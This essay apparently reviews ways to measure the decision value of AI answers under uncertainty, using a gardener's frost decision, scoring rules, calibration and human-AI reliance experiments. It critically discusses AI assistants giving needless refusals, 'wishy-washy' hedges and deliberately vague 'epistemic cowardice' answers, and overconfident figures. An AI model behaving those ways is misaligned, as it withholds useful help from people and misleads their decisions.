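# Measuring whether AI answers help people decide when the evidence is incomplete

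## What makes an answer useful when the evidence is incomplete

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude questions that the available evidence cannot settle, and then act on the answers. They ask whether a rash needs a doctor, or whether a landlord is likely to take them to court. Often nobody can check the answer against the truth at the time, and even a true answer may not help. Weather forecasters faced the same problem long before chatbots existed, and like economists and statisticians, they use usefulness as a standard. An answer's usefulness, or decision value, is how much better a person's decision turns out, on average, with the answer than without it.

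One spring afternoon, a gardener asks an AI assistant whether it will freeze that night. She has $100 worth of tomato seedlings outdoors that a frost would kill. Covers that last one night would save them all and cost $20. She knows that frost comes about one night in ten at this time of year, and at those odds she wouldn't buy the covers. But tonight is colder than usual, with a forecast low right at freezing, and a fair estimate from all the available evidence is a one in two chance of frost.

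If the assistant answers with a flat yes, the gardener will buy the covers. The overstatement does her no harm tonight, because spending $20 is the right choice when she has an even chance of losing $100. But the same answer harms her neighbour, who has only $30 worth of lettuce outside and would do better to risk the frost. Half of such nights pass without frost, so both of them will soon learn to trust the assistant's yes less.

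The answer "Frost is possible" is true, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to cover her seedlings. She already knew it, and it gives her no reason to change her estimate of a one-in-ten chance of frost, so she leaves them uncovered.

When an answer gives a 50% likelihood, one person may go to the shop while her neighbour stays at home, because each can weigh the same number against what they stand to lose.

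A refusal, such as "I can't predict the weather", leaves her estimate at one in ten. If the refusal also refers her to the national weather service, it is worth roughly as much to her as that service's forecast, minus the trouble of looking it up.

In *Forecast verification*, an online guide, meteorologists allow for one kind of overstatement, which is deliberately overforecasting a rare event when a miss would have serious consequences, as with fog at airports. But a forecaster working for an airport knows who will read the forecast and how a miss would affect them. A general-purpose assistant usually doesn't know how a miss would affect the people asking, and the effects can differ from one person to another.

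### Usefulness and the qualities close to it

The meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, named three ways a forecast can be good. It can match what the forecaster believes (consistency), match what happens (quality), or benefit the people who use it to make decisions (value). An AI answer is useful if it has value in Murphy's sense.

The words "than without it" in the definition mean that an answer's usefulness depends on what the person already knows. If the gardener already has the evening forecast open on her phone, the same "50% likely" is worth nothing to her. The theory in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) credits the AI only with what its information adds to what the person already knows, and separately counts what the person loses by using that information badly. That loss matters because experiments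 have found that good answers don't always lead to good decisions. *Learning to Interpret Forecasts* (2026), an economic model of a forecasting service, likewise values a forecast by the decisions customers make after interpreting it, not by the accuracy of the published number.

"On average" matters too, because the reply can be a good one to act on even if the night stays mild and the gardener has spent $20 on covers for nothing. Evaluators can calculate the reply's value by weighing the losses from both possible errors over many such nights.

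An answer can be accurate, meaning that it agrees with the truth, without being useful. *Forecast verification* gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is almost always right but which nobody needs. It also gives an example of the reverse, in which a weather model correctly predicts isolated thunderstorms in a region but puts them in the wrong places. That forecast is poor by most standard measures, but it may be very valuable to a forecaster writing the public bulletin for the region.

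Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statements prove true. It can only be judged over many answers, because one night's outcome can't show whether a "50%" chance of frost was calibrated. Suppose frost comes one night in ten, and an assistant tells a gardener "10% likely" every evening without looking at the sky or the forecast. The assistant is perfectly calibrated, but its answers never change what she does. Simeone (2026) makes the general point in the lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* by comparing two calibrated predictors, one that uses everything the observations reveal and one that ignores them and always returns the overall frequency.

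The test is harder to apply to prose, because a statement like "frost is possible" contains no number to check. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead applies the test to the reader's forecasts. It defines a language model (the kind of system behind these assistants) as calibrated for a given reader if its text enables that reader to make calibrated forecasts. Under this definition, the same paragraph can be calibrated for a meteorologist but not for the gardener.

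The constant "10%" lacks informativeness, the degree to which answers separate cases that turn out differently. Meteorologists call this resolution. Informative answers, too, can fail to be useful. Suppose the assistant can tell nights with a 1% chance of frost from nights with a 10% chance. If the gardener wouldn't buy covers on either kind of night, the distinction doesn't change the decision. Informative answers can also be wrong. An assistant that answered "no frost" before every frost and "frost" before every mild night would separate the two perfectly, but a gardener who believed it would cover the plants only on the mild nights.

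Vague answers are usually true but uninformative. A temperature forecast of "somewhere between −8 and 10 degrees" will hardly ever be wrong in April. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) states that the range has to be narrow enough for people to act on.

User satisfaction, meaning how pleased the person is with the reply, is the easiest of these qualities to measure and probably the least reliable guide. The gardener is tired and the shop is across town, so she would like to hear "you'll be fine". If the assistant asks for a rating, she gives it in the evening, before the frost, when she can't yet know whether the advice was good. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution*, the document that the AI company Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models, that by helpfulness they do not mean "pleasing the user". They want the model to attend to people's deeper goals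 as well as the immediate request.

### Four sources of uncertainty

"I'm not sure" can reflect different kinds of ignorance, and what the assistant should do next depends on which kind.

Sometimes the answer exists and the model does not have it. The weather service published an hourly forecast at noon, while the model's training data ended months ago. The remedy is to fetch the forecast or, failing that, to tell the gardener where to find it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in which the company sets out how its models should behave, has several cases of this kind. Asked for the population of Paraguay, the assistant should search the web for a current estimate and not recite an old census figure. Another case concerns the MD5 hash of the word "gremlin", a string of characters that any computer can work out from the word but that nobody can guess. A model that has not memorised it should admit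 this and point to the right tool. OpenAI treats a wrong hash as a violation even when "I believe" stands in front of it. A hedge does not rescue a guess when the true answer is a few seconds away. (OpenAI revised the document in August 2026; OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits among the changes.)

In other cases, the user has the missing fact. The assistant does not know where the garden is, whether it lies in a hollow where cold air collects, or whether the seedlings are in pots that could easily be moved indoors. The useful reply is then a question, or an answer that states its assumption so that the gardener can correct it. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes this kind of missing information from ambiguity. "Will it freeze?" is ambiguous if she might mean the air or the ground. If the location is missing,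 the question is clear, but the assistant lacks a detail it needs to answer it. Medicine's term for this shortfall is the inference gap, the difference between what is known at the point of care and what a decision about a particular patient requires.

Clarifying questions can also inconvenience people, so OpenAI has the assistant weigh that inconvenience against the consequences of a wrong assumption. If someone asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should answer for the city in New York and note that other Rochesters exist. It should ask for the name on the label when someone sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle, because a wrong guess about a medicine could do serious harm.

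Some questions have been studied very little. Suppose the seedlings are a new variety that the seller advertises as frost-hardy, and the only evidence is one small trial. Neither a search nor the gardener can supply the missing studies. A useful reply reports what the trial found, how little can be concluded from it, and what is known about related varieties. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes direct from indirect uncertainty, which is roughly the difference between doubt about a claim and doubt about the quality of the evidence behind it. The evidence for "half of such plants survive" is weaker if it comes from a trial with a dozen plants than if it comes from decades of records.

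Finally, sources or experts may disagree. Suppose one forecast for tonight has a low of −2 degrees and another has 3. Averaging them gives half a degree above freezing, which neither forecast supports and which hides the risk of frost from the gardener. It is better to give both forecasts and explain why they differ. If only the colder one accounts for the valley she lives in, the assistant should add that it is the better guide for her garden. Disagreement is different from thin research, though an assistant may be tempted to write "experts are unsure" in both cases. More data would help where research is thin, but experts may disagree even when there is plenty of data, and the task is then to judge whose interpretation is sounder.

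Other papers classify incomplete evidence differently. *RefusalBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline to answer at the right moments, sets separate expected responses for ambiguous, contradictory and missing information. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) covers missing documents, a model's lack of ability and badly posed questions, and links each to its own remedy. Neither has a separate category for questions that nobody has studied well. That omission matters for research on decisions, because people often have to act on such questions.

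Some uncertainty would remain even if all four gaps closed. With a perfect reading of the evidence and every fact about the garden, the odds for tonight might still be even. Simeone uses the standard term, aleatoric uncertainty, for what is left after accounting for the observations. The assistant then has nothing more to look up or ask about, so the most useful thing it can give is the probability.

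### Hedges, abstentions and equivocation

A hedge is a word, phrase or number that weakens a claim, such as "probably", "I think" or "60% likely". *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) traces the term to the linguist George Lakoff, who argued in 1973 that everyday concepts have vague boundaries and that hedges make statements fuzzier or less fuzzy. In 2010, Fraser described hedging as a way for speakers to show how far they commit themselves to the truth of a statement. A hedge can therefore soften either the content of a forecast, as in "a light frost", or the speaker's commitment to it, as in "probably a frost". Someone preparing for frost may need to buy different things for a light frost that is certain than for a hard frost that is only possible.

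*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes hedging language as words or phrases that soften a statement, such as "somewhat" and "possibly". Numerical probabilities are also hedges, since "there is a 60% chance it will freeze" is a weaker claim than "it will freeze", and they specify how much weaker the claim is.

Abstention means declining to answer. An assistant that abstains still affects the decision, because the gardener has to do something before dark, and buying nothing is also a choice. Simeone therefore treats abstention as one action among others and mentions two ways to score it. One is to charge a penalty for every abstention, and the other is to measure the outcome after someone else has taken over. The outcome is the better measure for the gardener, because a flat penalty would give the same score to a refusal that sends her to a good local forecast and one that doesn't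 refer her anywhere.

An answer equivocates when the evidence favours one side but the answer describes several without saying which is favoured. For example, "Clear skies favour frost, but a breeze can hold it off, so it is hard to say" equivocates if every available forecast has the breeze dying at sunset, which makes frost more likely. If the evidence is balanced, the same sentence is a fair report. Recognising equivocation therefore requires knowing the evidence as well as reading the answer.

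Askell and Carlsmith describe a closely related fault, "epistemic cowardice", in which a model gives deliberately vague or noncommittal answers to avoid controversy or to placate people. They class it as a breach of honesty. A model that equivocates merely out of habit leaves the gardener just as badly off.

### When a hedge helps and when it harms

Suppose that on another evening the chance of frost is 30%. An assistant that says only "No frost tonight" will be right on seven such nights out of ten, but it will lead the gardener to leave $100 of seedlings unprotected, when spending $20 would avoid an expected loss of $30. If the assistant adds "though there is about a 30% chance that I'm wrong", the answer is less definite, but it leads her to make the better decision and spend the $20.

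Band and colleagues make the same argument about medicine. If a model is unsure of a diagnosis but states one confidently, the doctor may confidently treat the wrong condition. If it instead gives condition A a 60% likelihood and names B and C as possibilities, the doctor has a most likely diagnosis and a reason to consider the others when choosing a treatment. Band and colleagues also criticize refusing to answer, because it withholds the plausible diagnoses and their likelihoods.

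OpenAI's rule of thumb is that the assistant should voice uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does, and should be more explicit as the doubt grows and as mistakes become more serious. By that rule, the assistant should mention the 30% to a gardener with seedlings outside but leave it out when someone is making small talk about the weather.

OpenAI also ranks outcomes, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, a confident wrong answer. The ranking suits questions with one leading guess, such as a date or a name. It suits the gardener less well, because a night without frost doesn't make "30% likely" a wrong answer, and a night with frost doesn't make it a right one. Ranking no answer above every hedged wrong answer is also debatable as a general rule. When acting on a wrong guess does little harm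 and acting on a right one helps a lot, a person may do better over many questions with hedged guesses than with refusals.

A hedge does harm when it hides what is known. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks why one company, Acme, wants to buy another. A good reply gives the reasons found in press reports, adds other plausible ones, and notes that neither company has confirmed anything. A bad reply says that Acme never gave an official reason, "so it's all just speculation at this point". Acme may well have given no reason, but the user doesn't learn about the reports, which were the most useful information the assistant had. Similarly, telling the gardener that frost is possible leaves out useful information when the evidence supports a 50% chance.

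Askell and Carlsmith write that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'", and they list "wishy-washy" replies given out of needless caution among the faults they want Claude to avoid. Such replies can look careful because nobody can later point to a false sentence in them.

A hedge can also become meaningless when an assistant uses it out of habit. If an assistant adds "but the weather is always hard to predict" to every reply, whether frost is nearly certain or nearly impossible, the gardener cannot use the phrase to judge the risk of frost, and she will sensibly stop reading it.

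## Measuring an answer by the decision it improves

A mild night doesn't show that the gardener was wrong to buy covers. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about a doctor looking at a photograph of a patient's skin. If such photographs most often show melanoma, the doctor was right to act on melanoma even if this patient turns out to have psoriasis. And because a missed melanoma can do far more harm than an unneeded test, the doctor may be right to test for melanoma even when psoriasis is more likely.

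Statistical decision theory allows for both chance and unequal costs by comparing average payoffs with the answer and without it.

### The parts of a decision problem

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sets out this comparison for people who decide with an AI's help. Its decision problem has a state that the person doesn't know (frost or no frost), a set of actions (cover the plants or leave them), and a payoff for each combination of state and action. The person also has a prior, the probability she gives to frost before reading anything. The assistant's answer is a signal, meaning anything she sees before choosing that may bear on the state.

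Suppose that frost now comes on 30% of nights. Two gardeners each have $100 worth of plants outside. A frost would kill all the plants if they were uncovered, but covered plants always survive. Covering the plants for one night costs gardener A $20. It costs gardener B $60 because her beds are awkward to cover.

If the chance of frost is p, leaving the plants uncovered costs $100 × p on average. Covering them costs A $20 whatever the weather, so she should cover them when p is above 20%. B should cover hers when p is above 60%. Each person's action threshold is the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces this way of counting costs to a 1922 paper by Ångström on weather warnings.

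Three formulas from Guo and colleagues then give the value of an answer. The rational baseline is the best average payoff that anyone could get from the prior alone:

R(∅) = max over d of E[S(d, ω)]

Here d is the action, ω is the state, S is the payoff and E is the average over states. The rational benchmark is the best average payoff for someone who also sees the signal V. For each value v that the signal can take, this ideal decision-maker works out the probability of frost given v and picks the best action. The benchmark is the average over all values of v:

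R(V) = E over v of ( max over d of E[S(d, ω) | v] )

The value of information is the difference between the two:

IV(V) = R(V) − R(∅)

This difference is never negative, because an ideal decision-maker can always ignore a signal. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to when an assistant should stop and ask the user something.

### Two gardeners and four kinds of answer

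Without an answer, A buys the covers because their certain cost of $20 is less than the $30 she would lose on average without them. Her baseline is −$20 a night. B's covers would cost $60, more than her average loss of $30, so she leaves her plants uncovered and her baseline is −$30 a night.

A perfect forecast would let A buy covers only on the 30% of nights that bring frost. She would spend $6 a night on average, so the forecast is worth $14 to her. B would spend $18, so it is worth $12 to her. No answer about frost can be worth more than these amounts to them.

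Suppose an assistant's answer is "10%" on half of all nights and "50%" on the other half, and both numbers are calibrated. On the "10%" nights, A leaves her plants uncovered and loses $10 on average. On the "50%" nights, she covers them, which costs $20. She loses $15 a night on average, so the answers are worth $5 a night to her. B's threshold is 60%, so she leaves her plants uncovered on both kinds of night, as she did before, and the answers are worth nothing to her.

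A second assistant says "30%" every night. It is calibrated too, but it only repeats the prior, and neither gardener gains anything.

A third assistant is overconfident: it gives "2%" on the nights when the first gives "10%", and "98%" when the first gives "50%". If A trusts these numbers, she acts as she did with the calibrated ones and still gains $5. B now buys covers on the "98%" nights, spending $60 to avoid an average loss of $50. Over all nights, the answers cost her an average of $5.

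| Answers | Worth to A | Worth to B | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecast | $14 | $12 | 0 |
| "10%" or "50%", calibrated | $5 | $0 | 0.17 |
| Always "30%" | $0 | $0 | 0.21 |
| "2%" or "98%", overconfident | $5 | −$5 | 0.29 |

The last column gives the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 for frost, 0 for no frost). Lower is better. The overconfident assistant scores worse than the one that always says "30%", yet A should prefer the overconfident one.

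Sometimes a forecast is useful only because it shows how uncertain the outcome is. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), where the baseline and benchmark first appeared in this form, uses the example of deciding whether to salt a parking lot. The expected low is 5 degrees every day, but the spread around it varies, so the chance of freezing is about 1%, 5%, 11% or 16%. Salting needlessly loses 10 points, and failing to salt before a freeze loses 100. Someone who knows only the average chance, about 8%, does best never to salt and loses an average of 7.96 points a day. Someone who sees the spread salts on the two riskier kinds of day and loses 5.69, so the forecast is worth 2.27 points a day. A display that shows only the expected low is worth nothing, because the expected low never changes.

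### Miscalibration and the action threshold

The overconfident answers hurt B and not A because their thresholds differ. When the assistant says "98%" and the true frequency is 50%, the error changes the decision only of people whose thresholds fall between those two numbers. B's threshold of 60% is in that range, while A's is 20%, so A makes the same decision either way. For those affected, the loss grows with the distance between the threshold and the true frequency. B loses $100 × (0.6 − 0.5), or $10, on each such night, and a gardener whose covers cost $90 would lose $40.

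The overconfident answers do just as well as the calibrated ones when a cover costs between $10 and $50. When it costs between $50 and $98, they do harm because people buy covers that aren't worth the price. When it costs between $2 and $10, they do a little harm because people skip the cover on nights when the answer is "2%".

B loses money because she believes the number. If she had kept a record and noticed that "98%" nights bring frost half the time, she would read "98%" as 50% and leave her plants uncovered. In the formulas above, the ideal decision-maker knows such records, so the overconfident answers have the same value of information as the calibrated ones, $5 for A and $0 for B. An evaluator who reported only that value would miss the $5 that B loses.

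Calibration protects people who have no such record. If frost follows "50%" half the time, the action that looks best at 50% is the best one on average, whatever the person has at stake. Someone who knows nothing beyond the prior can't lose on average by believing a calibrated answer. *U-Calibration* (2023) gives a version of this result for a forecaster who doesn't know the person's payoffs. Calibrated forecasts keep regret low whatever those payoffs are, but forecasts can also do this without being calibrated. A very slight shift in forecasts can sharply raise the usual calibration error while barely changing people's payoffs. Suppose an assistant says 49.8%, 50.1% and 50.3% on three successive nights and never repeats a number. Because each number appears only once, frost follows it either always or never, which looks like terrible calibration. Yet almost nobody would have acted differently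 if the assistant had said "50%" each time.

### Scoring answers when the stakes are unknown

These calculations require the price of the covers, which a general-purpose assistant seldom knows. This is probably the most practical objection to measuring answers by the decisions they improve.

An assistant can avoid this problem by stating the probability. Hullman and colleagues show that, for a reader with no other information, being told the probability of each state given the evidence is as good as being told the best action.

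Evaluators have a harder problem, because they have to rank assistants without knowing who will use them. Sometimes one assistant is at least as good as another for everybody. Statisticians call this a Blackwell ordering, and Guo and colleagues show how to test for it in yes-or-no problems by checking each possible threshold. The "10% or 50%" assistant passes this test against the one that always says "30%", because it is worth more to anyone whose covers cost between $10 and $50 and the same to everyone else. But often neither assistant is at least as good at every threshold. When people take the numbers at face value, A does better with the overconfident assistant than with the constant "30%", and B does worse.

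The evaluator then has to average over users, and a proper scoring rule does this implicitly. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the probability they actually believe. The Brier score qualifies. If the true chance is p and the forecaster reports q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term doesn't depend on the report, and the second is smallest when q equals p. In the example, the first term averages 0.17 for both the calibrated and the overconfident assistant, and the overconfident assistant's overstatements add about 0.12.

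To see the averaging, imagine many gardeners with $100 worth of plants each and cover costs spread evenly from $0 to $100. For each, work out how much more she loses than she would with a perfect forecast. The average over all of them is $50 times the Brier score. That comes to $8.50 a night with the calibrated answers, $10.50 with the constant "30%", and $14.42 with the overconfident answers. Compared with the constant "30%", then, the calibrated assistant is worth $2 a night to the average gardener in this crowd, and the overconfident one costs her $3.92. (Flores and colleagues state the result without the factor of one half, which makes no difference to the ranking.)

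Other scores correspond to other crowds. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, ask of each common metric whether any mixture of decisions would rank forecasters in the same way. For yes-or-no decisions they report the following:

- The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight.
- Log loss, the other common proper rule, gives most weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. A threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%.
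- Accuracy gives all its weight to a threshold of 50%, which suits only people for whom both errors are equally bad.
- Expected calibration error, a standard measure of the gap between stated confidence and observed frequency, matches no mixture of such decisions at all.

Accuracy and calibration error can both miss differences in how useful the assistants are to the gardeners. If an evaluator counts any answer above 50% as a prediction of frost, all three imperfect assistants are right on 70% of nights, so they have the same accuracy. Calibration error is zero for both the assistant that answers either 10% or 50% and the one that always answers 30%, although only the first is of any use to A.

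Schneider and colleagues object to the Brier score as well. They call its even weighting of decision thresholds "pathological" because real decisions rarely have thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, and they say the same of the weightings behind log loss and accuracy. They propose that evaluators state which thresholds they expect and weight the score to match. In their experiments, scores built this way consistently tracked how well the resulting decisions turned out, and conventional scores did not.

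Flores and colleagues propose the simpler method of averaging only over a plausible range of thresholds. Before scoring a forecast that falls outside the range, the evaluator moves it to the nearest end of the range. With a range of 10% to 50%, "2%" becomes 10% and "98%" becomes 50%, so the overconfident assistant gets the same score as the calibrated one. That result is right if every user's threshold is in the range.

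The choice of range can reverse a ranking. Doctors often recommend tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer once a patient's estimated risk passes a threshold, which guidelines put anywhere from 1.66% to 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four models for predicting that risk. One of them, tuned to a threshold of 2%, had by far the worst ordinary Brier score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for the other three), but it was the best of the four within the range of thresholds that doctors use.

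Few researchers choose their metrics this way. Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common metric at two of the conferences, and fewer than 15% of the papers used proper scoring rules. For a general-purpose assistant, there may be no narrow range of thresholds to choose, because some users would act on a 1% risk and others wouldn't act on a 90% risk. The Brier score, which weights all thresholds evenly, is then a reasonable default, though not a neutral one. It also doesn't account for the sums at stake, so a $100 garden and a $100,000 orchard count the same if their owners would act at the same threshold.

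### Different starting points

People who ask the same question may start from very different beliefs.

Some of them simply know more. Guo and colleagues therefore also measure what a signal adds to the information already present in a person's own decisions:

ACIV(V; D) = R(D ∪ V) − R(D)

D stands for the decisions the person makes unaided, and ACIV for "agent-complementary information value".

This added value can exceed the value of the answer alone. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, and their errors are independent. When only one of them has assessed the patient, a positive result means a 6.5% chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the disease, the chance is 83%. The AI might look worthless when tested alone, because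 its result would never change a treatment, but it could be very valuable when combined with the doctor's assessment.

A calibrated answer can also mislead a user who has information the assistant lacks. Suppose that when the assistant says "10%", frost follows on one night in ten across all gardens, but on one night in four in gardens that lie in a hollow. If A knows her garden lies in a hollow, she should cover her plants on those nights, even though 10% is below her threshold. Hullman and colleagues make this point about doctors, who may notice things in a patient that aren't in the model's data. The model's probability is then calibrated for the information it has, but not for what the doctors know.

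Other people start with a wrong belief. If A thinks frost comes only one night in ten, she leaves her plants uncovered and loses $30 a night on average. The assistant that always says "30%" would persuade her to spend $20 a night on covers instead, saving her $10 a night. The formula gives this assistant a value of zero, because the rational baseline assumes she already knew the true frequency. To measure this gain, an evaluator has to replace the baseline with what people actually do without an answer, which requires an experiment with a comparison group.

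The rational baseline is still useful in such an experiment. Wu and colleagues point out that participants can beat random guessing without looking at the information, just by always choosing the action that usually works best. Only participants who do better than the best fixed action show that they learned something from what they saw.

### Real readers

Nobody calculates like the ideal decision-maker in the formulas, and the frameworks' developers agree. They use that ideal as an upper limit against which to measure what people achieve. The gap can show where an answer's value is lost.

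Wu and colleagues divide the shortfall into belief loss and optimization loss. They calculate how well an ideal decision-maker could have done by seeing only the choices people made. If even the ideal decision-maker does badly, the people never picked up the information, which is a belief loss. If the ideal decision-maker does well using choices that served the people badly, the people had the information but used it poorly, which is an optimization loss. A gardener who bought covers on exactly the wrong nights would have a large optimization loss and no belief loss. The division is rough when people choose between only two actions, because very different beliefs can lead to the same choice. It works better if the experimenter also asks people for a probability.

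*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar division for people who make their own judgement before seeing the AI's. It defines reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person ends up with the AI's recommendation. The baseline is the payoff from always following the AI or always following oneself, whichever is higher. The benchmark is the payoff of someone who chooses ideally between their own judgement and the AI's in each case. A person can fall short of this benchmark by following the AI too often or too rarely (reliance loss), or by following it in the wrong cases (discrimination loss).

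The distinction changed the interpretation of earlier experiments. In one, participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. They did better than either the AI or people alone. The original researchers suspected that explanations led participants to trust the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow it more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. Warning participants to trust the AI less would therefore have helped little, while showing them which answers were doubtful might have helped a lot.

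In a second experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that their judgements could add almost nothing, so the study had little chance of showing that people and AI do better together. In a third, participants estimated the probability that a defendant would be arrested again and also gave a yes-or-no prediction. They did better on the probabilities, which suggests that people can form a fairly good belief and still decide badly.

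People can see an AI's answer and still leave much of its useful information out of their decision. Guo and colleagues (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the information value available in the task, and people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. After people had seen the AI's predictions, their judgements still contained only about 30%. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, found that a flickering face was the clue people missed most and the one the AI used best. Seeing the AI's prediction only partly made up for missing that clue.

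More valuable information doesn't reliably produce better decisions either. Guo and colleagues asked 421 people to estimate house prices with one of two AI models. The models were about equally accurate, but one used features that participants couldn't interpret, so it could add more to their judgement. Overall, that model reduced their errors by 6.2 percentage points and the other by 6.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model that could add more did clearly better (6.9 against 5.3 points) only when participants also saw an explanation that highlighted where it offered new information.

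For squared error and similar losses, Amin and colleagues show that a person's actual gain is the value the AI adds minus the penalty for using it imperfectly. The penalty can exceed the value, in which case the person would have done better without the AI. One cause they study is double-counting. Suppose B has already read the evening forecast, which rightly raises her estimate from 30% to 50%. The assistant then gives an estimate of "50%" based on the same forecast. If she takes this as independent confirmation, she raises her estimate again, to 70%. That is above her threshold, so she spends $60 to avoid an average loss of $50. The calibrated answer has done her the same harm as the overconfident "98%", and the assistant could have prevented it by naming its source.

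The ideal limit is hard to estimate for answers in prose. An evaluator can count how often frost follows a forecast of "50%", but two paragraphs are rarely the same, so their outcomes can't be counted this way. Guo and colleagues, working with reviews and exam questions, used two estimates. The first treats every case as unique, which sets the limit too high because each outcome then looks perfectly predictable. The second groups similar cases, which sets it too low because grouping discards some of the information. The true limit lies between the two estimates, which may be far apart when answers are long and varied.

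### Answers that serve understanding

Many people who ask about frost aren't about to buy anything. They may want to know why clear nights are colder, or whether late frosts have become rarer.

The theory can apply even when a reader has no practical decision to make, because Wu and colleagues count reporting a belief as an action, with a proper scoring rule as the payoff. For example, an evaluator can ask a curious reader who owns no plants how likely a late frost is next year, then score the reply. Band and colleagues' definition of calibration, which is based on the reader's own forecasts, fits this approach.

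An explanation may also improve decisions that nobody can list in advance. Someone who understands why clear, still nights are colder will judge better on many later evenings, including those when she doesn't ask an assistant. Testing her on a single night would understate what she learned. A fairer test would give her a range of new nights and cover costs, and compare her choices with those of people who had read something else.

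This measure can't assess the quality of every reply. Wu and colleagues exclude questions that have no right answer to score against, such as how a chart made someone feel. The measure also can't assess a reply that comforts a gardener who has just lost her plants to frost. She has no choice left for the reply to improve, so its decision value is zero whether or not it was a good reply.

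## How precise an answer should be

An assistant can answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether frost will come tonight, with one probability. Many other questions call for a date or an amount, so the assistant also has to choose how precise to be. Suppose the gardener wants to plant out her seedlings after the last frost of spring and asks when that will be. "Before June" is almost certainly true, but she would probably wait weeks longer than she needs to. "24 April" is exact but probably wrong. A wider range is more likely to contain the true date, but it gives her less information.

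### What readers prefer

*Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (Yaniv and Foster, 1990) describes an early study of this trade-off. Participants imagined being a senator who asks two aides for quick estimates and later compares them with the truth. One aide estimates that federal education spending in 1987 was $20 to $40 billion, and the other estimates $18 to $20 billion. The true figure was $22.5 billion, which is inside the first range and just above the second. Participants then said which aide they would rather consult in future.

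*Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) reports three later studies in which participants ranked such estimates. One question was how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. Participants knew that the answer was 159, yet 90% preferred the estimate "140 to 150" to "50 to 300".

Yaniv and Foster modelled these preferences with a score that adds a penalty for error to a penalty for width. Lower is better:

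L = |t − m| / g + α ln(g)

Here t is the true value, m is the midpoint of the range, g is its width, and α sets how much width matters. The model divides the error by the width because people judge a miss more harshly when the estimate was more precise. If two people arrive at 5:15, the one who promised "5:00" seems later than the one who promised "fivish". *Accuracy-Informativeness Tradeoff for Interval Forecast Comparison* (Isengildina and Mattos, 2015) gives Yaniv and Foster's value of α as 0.74. With that value, "140 to 150" scores 3.1 and "50 to 300" scores 4.1, so the model matches the participants' choice.

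The formula describes what people like, but it would be a poor way to grade an assistant. If the midpoint is off by 10, the best-scoring range is 13.5 wide, too narrow to include the truth. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests language models with a version of a proper score for ranges. This score adds the width of the range to a penalty for each unit by which the truth falls outside it. The penalty is 2/(1 − c) per unit, where c is the stated confidence, so it is 20 for a 90% range and 40 for a 95% range.

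By that score, the participants' preference was reasonable for some purposes. The range "140 to 150" misses by 9. As a 90% range it scores 10 + 20 × 9 = 190, which is better than the 250 that "50 to 300" scores because its only penalty is its width. As a 95% range it scores 370, which is worse. Whether a narrow range that just misses is better than a wide one that contains the answer therefore depends on how much more a miss harms the reader than a wide range does.

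Participants in the United Nations study had nothing at stake. In a small experiment by Isengildina and Mattos, 39 students said what they would pay for forecasts of a share price, compared with a reference forecast priced at $30. They offered about $4 more for a range that contained the final price, and about $2.50 less for each extra dollar of width. Yaniv and Foster's formula gives no similar extra credit to a range for containing the correct value.

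### How people choose their precision

People who give estimates also seem to give up accuracy to be more informative. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997), Yaniv and Foster asked students 42 general-knowledge questions. One group had to give ranges they were 95% sure contained the answer, but only 43% of the ranges did. These ranges were not significantly wider than those of another group, who answered as if a friend had asked in conversation. To be right 95% of the time, the typical student would have had to make the ranges 17 times as wide. A range of "200 to 260 million" for the US population would become one from below zero to 740 million.

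The widths of the ranges were still informative, because students gave wider ranges when their errors were larger. The typical error was about equal to the width of the range. A reader who knows this can take "the 1920s" to mean "probably within a decade or two of the 1920s", but she will be wrong far more often than she expects if she takes "95%" literally.

*Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer, 2002) studied how people choose how precise to be. Participants answered each question twice, for example naming a three-year and a ten-year period for Boris Becker's last Wimbledon title. They then chose which answer they would give as an expert witness before a government committee. Across three experiments, they chose the more precise answer about 55% of the time.

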